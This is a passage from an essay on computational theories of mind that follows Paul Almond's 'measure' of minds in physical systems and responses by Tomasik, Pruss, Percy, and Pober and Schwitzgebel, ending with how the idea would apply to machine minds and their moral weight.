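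Almond also told loqi that he took universal realizability "at face value", which freed him from worries about consistency, and that measure made things statistically predictable. loqi still couldn't see where the statistics came from. The definition of measure doesn't explain why being easy to find should affect what you expect to see. A billion red-ball computers would at least mean more people about to see red, but when there is one computer of each kind, a longer detector doesn't remove anybody. Almond said it was "almost like you have more minds in one situation than another". There are more minds if each successful detector brings its own into existence, but someone who doesn't already believe that has little reason to derive odds from the number of detectors.

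The physicist Cristi Stoica also starts from the fact that a computer runs many computations at once, and concludes that minds aren't computations. If they were, a computer would have different and possibly opposite thoughts at the same time, and Stoica argues that human minds don't have this ambiguity. Almond could reply that the different thoughts belong to different minds, each of which finds its own thoughts definite.

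### The choice of language

How long a detector is depends on the programming language. Under the standard measure of complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, a number's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Scientific American's *The Strange Story of the Algorithm Meant to Solve Life, the Universe* uses the example of 25,041,903, Kolmogorov's date of birth written as a number. In a language with a built-in command for his birthday, that program could be a single word.

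A language with a built-in command for decrypting the blue-ball mind could likewise make blue more likely than red. But we can always put a translator in front of a program written in another language, so changing languages never adds more than the translator's length to the program. If the translators between two languages are about 1,000 bits long, a difference of 10 bits between two detectors could easily disappear or be reversed, but a difference of 10^21 bits would hardly change. With any ordinary language, then, Almond can say you are almost certainly not a mind in a wall, but he can't give exact odds for the balls.

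The word "ordinary" needs a definition, because somebody could design a language in which one short command stands for an entire mind, and that mind would then be easy to find in a wall. Almond worked on this problem in another essay, "What is a Low Level Language". He said in the thread that he wanted a language as free as possible from "prejudice towards particular applications". He proposed comparing two languages directly, without referring to a third language, to hardware or to physics, to see which came closer to having no information content of its own. One commenter replied that Almond really needed a language that gives complicated things long descriptions, and that this is a prejudice too.

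If no such test singles out a language, measure depends on someone's choice of language, and Searle could say that it is observer-relative after all. Jessica Taylor, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, doesn't consider this dependence fatal. She compares it with the universal prior, a method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs and also depends on a choice of language, or "reference machine". With some reference machines, the prior predicts that a row of zeros will probably be followed by a 1. These machines look weird to us, although it's hard to say exactly why without relying on another reference machine. Someone using a strange reference machine can correct their predictions as more data comes in, but it's harder to see what would correct a strange choice of measure, since a mind with very little measure feels the same as any other.

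### Cats and chairs

Almond's third essay also answers a series of objections. The tenth, which Tomasik quotes, begins, "What you say about algorithms, you could as easily say about physical objects." The argument is that we could write a detection algorithm for cats or chairs, and a complex enough one would find a cat where we see none, which raises the question of whether that cat exists.

Tomasik uses a similar example to defend the view that minds are algorithms. Any big enough block of matter contains the shape of a table, if we carve it out in our imagination, but nobody concludes that being a table has nothing to do with shape. We use the word "table" for things that are more naturally seen as tables. Tomasik thinks we can treat algorithms the same way, because there is no further fact about whether a table, or a mind, is really there.

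Almond can't give this answer, because he wanted measure to determine what you should expect to see. He thought there was a small chance that you are one of the hidden minds. He also said in the thread that he had to apply the argument to everything, since applying it only to minds would be "some weird kind of dualism", in which minds follow different rules from the rest of the physical world. It follows that there is a cat in every empty armchair, though with very little measure.

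## From minds to all of reality, and later uses of the idea, 2010 to 2026

Almond's theory implies that there is a cat in every empty armchair, so it is no longer just a theory of minds. About a year after the discussion under steven0461's post, Almond returned to his series and added a comment about his plans for it. Part 4 would answer objections, including some from Less Wrong members, and he hoped Part 5 would generalize "into a cosmological view". The cosmology came in Part 4 instead, which he called "The Cosmological Many-Interpretations View". He had already sketched the idea in 2009, when loqi asked what he thought of a science fiction novel.

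### The dust hypothesis

The novel was *Permutation City* by Greg Egan, in which Paul Durham experiments with an upload of himself. A computer calculates the moments of the upload's life out of order, and the upload, who is counting aloud, notices nothing. Perhaps the order and location of events don't matter, and events scattered across the universe like dust could make up a mind and the world around it. Durham later starts a simulated world, shuts it down, and expects its inhabitants to carry on in the dust.

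Almond told loqi that his argument supported "something a bit like the dust hypothesis", with some significant differences. One is that Egan's characters only rearrange pieces of reality, whereas a detection algorithm can process its input in any way a program can. Almond held that anything such an algorithm could in principle produce from an object, or from part of one, is an object in its own right.

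That includes a mind's surroundings. If interpretation made the self-encrypting mind real but not the virtual chair it sits on, minds would exist in a way that chairs don't.

Another difference is measure. Almond thought Egan's characters would lose a huge amount of it, which "could cause philosophical issues", though they would feel no different afterward. A fairly short detector can find them while the computer is running, but not once they are dust. So an inhabitant who didn't know whether Durham had switched off the computer yet should bet heavily that he hadn't.

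### Something from nothing

Almond thought his view didn't need anything like Egan's dust to exist first, because an algorithm can have an output without an input. The detector that ignores a wall and prints a stored copy of a mind doesn't need the wall. On Almond's view, the mind it describes would exist anyway, as an abstraction of nothing, and further objects would exist as abstractions of that mind. He concluded that if every abstraction of an object physically exists, the existence of a physical reality is "mandatory".

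Almond didn't put numbers on this, but the halving rule, under which each extra bit in a detector halves a mind's weight, shows how it might work. Suppose a program that prints your mind directly needs 10^21 bits. Suppose also that a 1,000-bit program can generate a whole universe from simple laws, and that another 1,000 bits are enough to find you in it. (A thousand bits can pick out one place from about 10^301.) Generating the universe and finding you in it takes only 2,000 bits, so it contributes vastly more to your weight than printing your mind directly. You should therefore expect to find yourself in a world with simple laws, rather than to be a mind that exists by itself.

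That would be a good result for a theory that starts with nothing. It also makes the substrate much less basic than in the first essay. The computer that runs an upload is now an abstraction too, and it matters only because it's on a short route to the upload's mind. Almond called the last essay in the series "Convergence on the Mathematical Universe", a phrase associated with the physicist Max Tegmark, who proposed that physical reality is a mathematical structure and that all such structures exist.

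loqi asked whether *any* definition of physical existence would make a physical reality mandatory. Most wouldn't, since we can define "unicorn" without getting any unicorns. Almond's definition does more because programs have outputs in the abstract, whether or not there is a world, and he counts the outputs as physical. But someone who thinks there might have been nothing at all will reject the definition for that very reason. Almond was suspicious of a similar move in theology, and wrote a refutation of Alvin Plantinga's argument that God must exist if God is so much as possible.

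### Tomasik's sum

Brian Tomasik wanted to weigh interpretations for an ethical purpose, to judge how good or bad things are for any physical system, such as a pilot's brain, an aphid or a minute of a solar flare. His ideal tool is a "sentience classifier", a program that takes a description of the system and outputs its emotions and a number, such as "joy" and +100.

The difficulty is that the system runs different computations under different interpretations. Tomasik's proposal is to use all of them:

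moral value of p = Σ V(c(p,i)) × w(p,i,c(p,i))

Here p is the physical system, i is an interpretation, and c(p,i) is the computation we get by interpreting p according to i. V is the moral value of that computation and w is the weight of the interpretation. We multiply the two for every possible interpretation and add up the results. For each system, the weights add up to 1.

Tomasik suggests making an interpretation's weight proportional to 2^-K, where K is its complexity. K might be the length of the shortest program that takes a full description of the system and outputs a description of the computation at every step. Suppose the system is a mind in pain under an interpretation with K = 10, which we value at -50, and a mind in bliss under a more contrived one with K = 13, which we value at +50. If these are the only interpretations, their weights are 8/9 and 1/9, and the weighted total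 is about -39.

Tomasik credits Almond with the general approach of assigning a measure to how much a system implements an algorithm. But he read the details of Almond's essay only after writing most of his own, so the two seem to have found the link between length and weight independently. Tomasik also lets other factors affect the weight, such as how reliably the system follows the program and what it would have done with different inputs.

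He noticed an awkward consequence of his formula. We can interpret any physical process as running a program that goes from one state to another whatever its input, by choosing a moment and calling everything before it the first state and everything after it the second. This interpretation is very short, and the process would still fit it if circumstances changed. Complicated programs that run for only a few steps have a similar advantage, because even a contrived interpretation of a few steps needs few rules.

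The weights differ so much that the simplest interpretations could dominate the total. If the trivial interpretation of a brain is 1,000 bits shorter than the one that finds a person, it has about 10^301 times the weight. The person's pain would then hardly affect the total unless the trivial computation had almost no value. Tomasik thinks its value might be small enough to avoid this problem. Alternatively, we could accept that simple computations matter most, in which case suffering in fundamental physics might outweigh anything that people or animals feel.

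He also considered a formula that treats each computation as a hypothesis about what produced the system. It gives higher scores to computations that are simple and predict the system's physical details. The two-state program scores poorly because it predicts almost nothing. But if the system runs for long enough, the laws of physics may score highest, which would leave the original question unanswered.

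Almond avoids part of this problem because he uses measure to compare minds that you might be, and you can't be a two-state program. He may still have trouble with simple minds, because if they are generally easier to find than complicated ones, and you might have been one, it's surprising that you are human.

If the weights give an absurd answer, though, Tomasik can change them. He treats consciousness, like being a table, as something we attribute to physical systems. He allows that you are "kinda sorta" your wall, if you want to extend your identity that far, because defining "you" is "just poetry". Some interpretations are still more useful than others, although usefulness was not enough for Almond. If we learn that a dog is thirsty, we can predict that it will look for its water bowl, but finding a thirsty dog in a wall's molecules doesn't help us predict where they will go next.

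### Hidden levels of physics

In 2018 the philosopher Alexander Pruss raised a problem for theories that judge interpretations by their length. It concerns people who think that minds are computations and that everything is ultimately physical. They have to restrict which interpretations count, or every object will think infinitely many thoughts. The only promising restriction Pruss knows of is to require a short description in a language whose basic terms refer to the fundamental things in physics.

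He asks us to imagine a world just like ours down to the level of atoms. Electrons may be fundamental in our world, but in the other one they consist of smaller things, which consist of smaller things still, and the relations between the levels are complicated. The people there have brains like ours and behave as we do. But an interpretation of their brains has to start at the lowest level, so it may be too long to count as valid. In that case they don't think, or at least not as we do. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why our world happens to have few enough levels for us to think.

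A commenter asked what the extra length was relative to, and why a comparison of the two worlds shouldn't start from the electrons, which behave the same way in both. Pruss replied that he was worried about the absolute length, and that starting anywhere but the bottom would be ad hoc.

Almond set no limit on a detector's length, so the people in the deeper world would still have minds, but with less measure. Suppose the hidden levels add 1,000 bits to every detector. If you know you live in that world and wonder which of two people you are, the odds don't change, because both detectors are longer by the same amount. But if you don't know which world you live in, you should be practically certain that it's the shallow one. Almond might have welcomed this as an application of Occam's razor, but it is a strong conclusion to reach about subatomic physics without doing an experiment.

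Tomasik's weights add up to 1 for each system, so adding 1,000 bits to every interpretation would leave them unchanged. However, some interpretations apply directly to the lowest level and wouldn't get any longer. They would take weight away from the interpretation under which the system contains a person, so the same pain in the same kind of brain would count for less. Tomasik could choose to start from atoms instead, but if Almond did so, a human choice would affect the odds.

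### Too many minds

Pruss assumed that we want to keep minds out of most objects. In *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, a 2024 draft that doesn't cite Almond, Chris Percy wonders whether that's worth what we would have to give up. Percy thinks computational theories of consciousness have three attractions: the computation plays a causal role, it can run on any suitable substrate, and only a modest number of things turn out to be conscious. Percy argues that none of the theories examined in the draft keeps all three in full.

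Like SilasBarta, Percy doesn't see Searle's wall as much of a threat, but finds ordinary devices more troublesome. Suppose a circuit has two inputs and two outputs, each 0 or 1. The first output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and the second is 1 if both are. We can read either output alone as a logical operation, a different one in each case, or read both together as the sum of the inputs. Nothing in the circuit makes one of these descriptions the correct one.

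We could say that the circuit runs all three algorithms. This needn't mean that minds are everywhere, since the algorithm for consciousness might be so intricate that few objects run it. Percy would like theorists to specify such an algorithm so that we can look for it. But we also have to decide where a system ends, and it is harder to accept every boundary than every algorithm. A person constantly exchanges heat, light and air with the surroundings. If every boundary counts, there may be one conscious system that stops at your skin, another that includes a nearby river, and any number of others.

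Percy ends by recommending that computationalists accept all these minds. We may be reluctant only because we evolved to look for minds in things that respond to us, especially other people. Almond had accepted even more minds in 2009, and measure gives him a way to handle the extra ones. If the system that includes the river contains the same mind as the system that stops at your skin, it is another way of finding you rather than an additional mind.

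Percy's objection to integrated information theory also applies to measure. The theory gives each system a score for how much its parts work as a whole, and where systems overlap, only the one with the highest score is conscious. Percy objects that having the highest score has no effects of its own, because the parts would do the same things anyway. Similarly, making a mind harder to find without changing what it does would not change anything it says.

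### Other chemistries

Some critics think the case for substrate independence fails at a much earlier step. Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block have criticized the argument based on replacing neurons one at a time, because they think a different material is unlikely to duplicate exactly what human neurons do.

Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026), agree that humanlike consciousness probably needs a substrate like ours, but argue that this still allows other kinds of consciousness in other substrates. They prefer the term "substrate flexibility", which comes in degrees, as with a cup that can be made of glass or ceramic but not of air.

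Their argument is about aliens. The observable universe contains roughly a trillion galaxies, so even one technological civilization per billion galaxies would make a thousand. In one survey, the median estimate was over one per galaxy. These species would have complex goals, communication and cooperation, and they probably wouldn't all share our chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from 20 amino acids, but there are about 10^54 possible sets of amino acids, and thousands of them may work at least as well as ours in some respects. Where sulfuric acid takes the place of water, life might also use silicon widely, though probably not as the backbone of its molecules.

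Pober and Schwitzgebel then apply a Copernican principle, that we shouldn't assume we are special without good reason. They argue that it would be strange if, among all these sophisticated species, only those with our chemistry were conscious. Their argument depends mostly on this step, which is open to doubt because only a conscious species can wonder whether it is typical. We would therefore find ourselves conscious even if nearly all the others were not. The principle seems better as a reason for a starting assumption than as evidence about the aliens.

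Even if the argument works, it shows only that consciousness can occur in some very different substrates. Almond thought it could occur in any substrate, and asked how much measure each gives to a mind. He could also accept much of what the biological critics say. If a silicon chip can't do exactly what a neuron does, a short detector applied to an upload will find a mind that is only similar to the original person's. To find exactly the right mind, the detector would have to supply the missing details itself, which would make it longer.

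### Measuring a machine mind

Pober and Schwitzgebel don't see good evidence that any machine is conscious yet, but they don't rule out conscious machines in the future. In Almond's view, every computer already contains minds under some interpretation, even when it's switched off, so the useful question is how much measure a particular mind has there.

This is different from how conscious the machine is, because a mind with very little measure could have experiences as vivid as yours. Percy mentions a suggestion by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, that today's large neural networks are "slightly conscious", which sounds like a dim version of what we have rather than a mind with little measure.

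To estimate the measure of a mind on an ordinary computer, we would need the length of a detector that turns voltages into bits, bits into the program's data, and data into thoughts. Complicated software would tend to make the detector longer, while redundant hardware would give it more places to search. A detector for a brain wouldn't have to decode software, but it would have to handle billions of neurons that aren't all alike. Nobody knows which detector would be shorter, so we can't tell from Almond's view whether moving from a brain to a computer would increase or reduce your measure.

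Almond told loqi that he wasn't much interested in whether a mind has inputs and outputs, so an AI that never communicated with anyone could have as much measure as one that did. He did think some minds with very little measure might be hard to connect to the outside world. If we can hold a conversation with a machine, at least some of what happens inside it is easy to interpret, but we can't conclude that a mind is producing the answers.

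Using measure to decide how well to treat machines would be risky. Suppose a company scrambles a suffering machine's memory, making its mind 10 bits harder to find. If moral weight halves with each extra bit, the suffering now counts for about a thousandth as much. Tomasik could reject that result and choose different weights, but Almond would have to say that you are now much less likely to be the machine, even though it suffers exactly as before.
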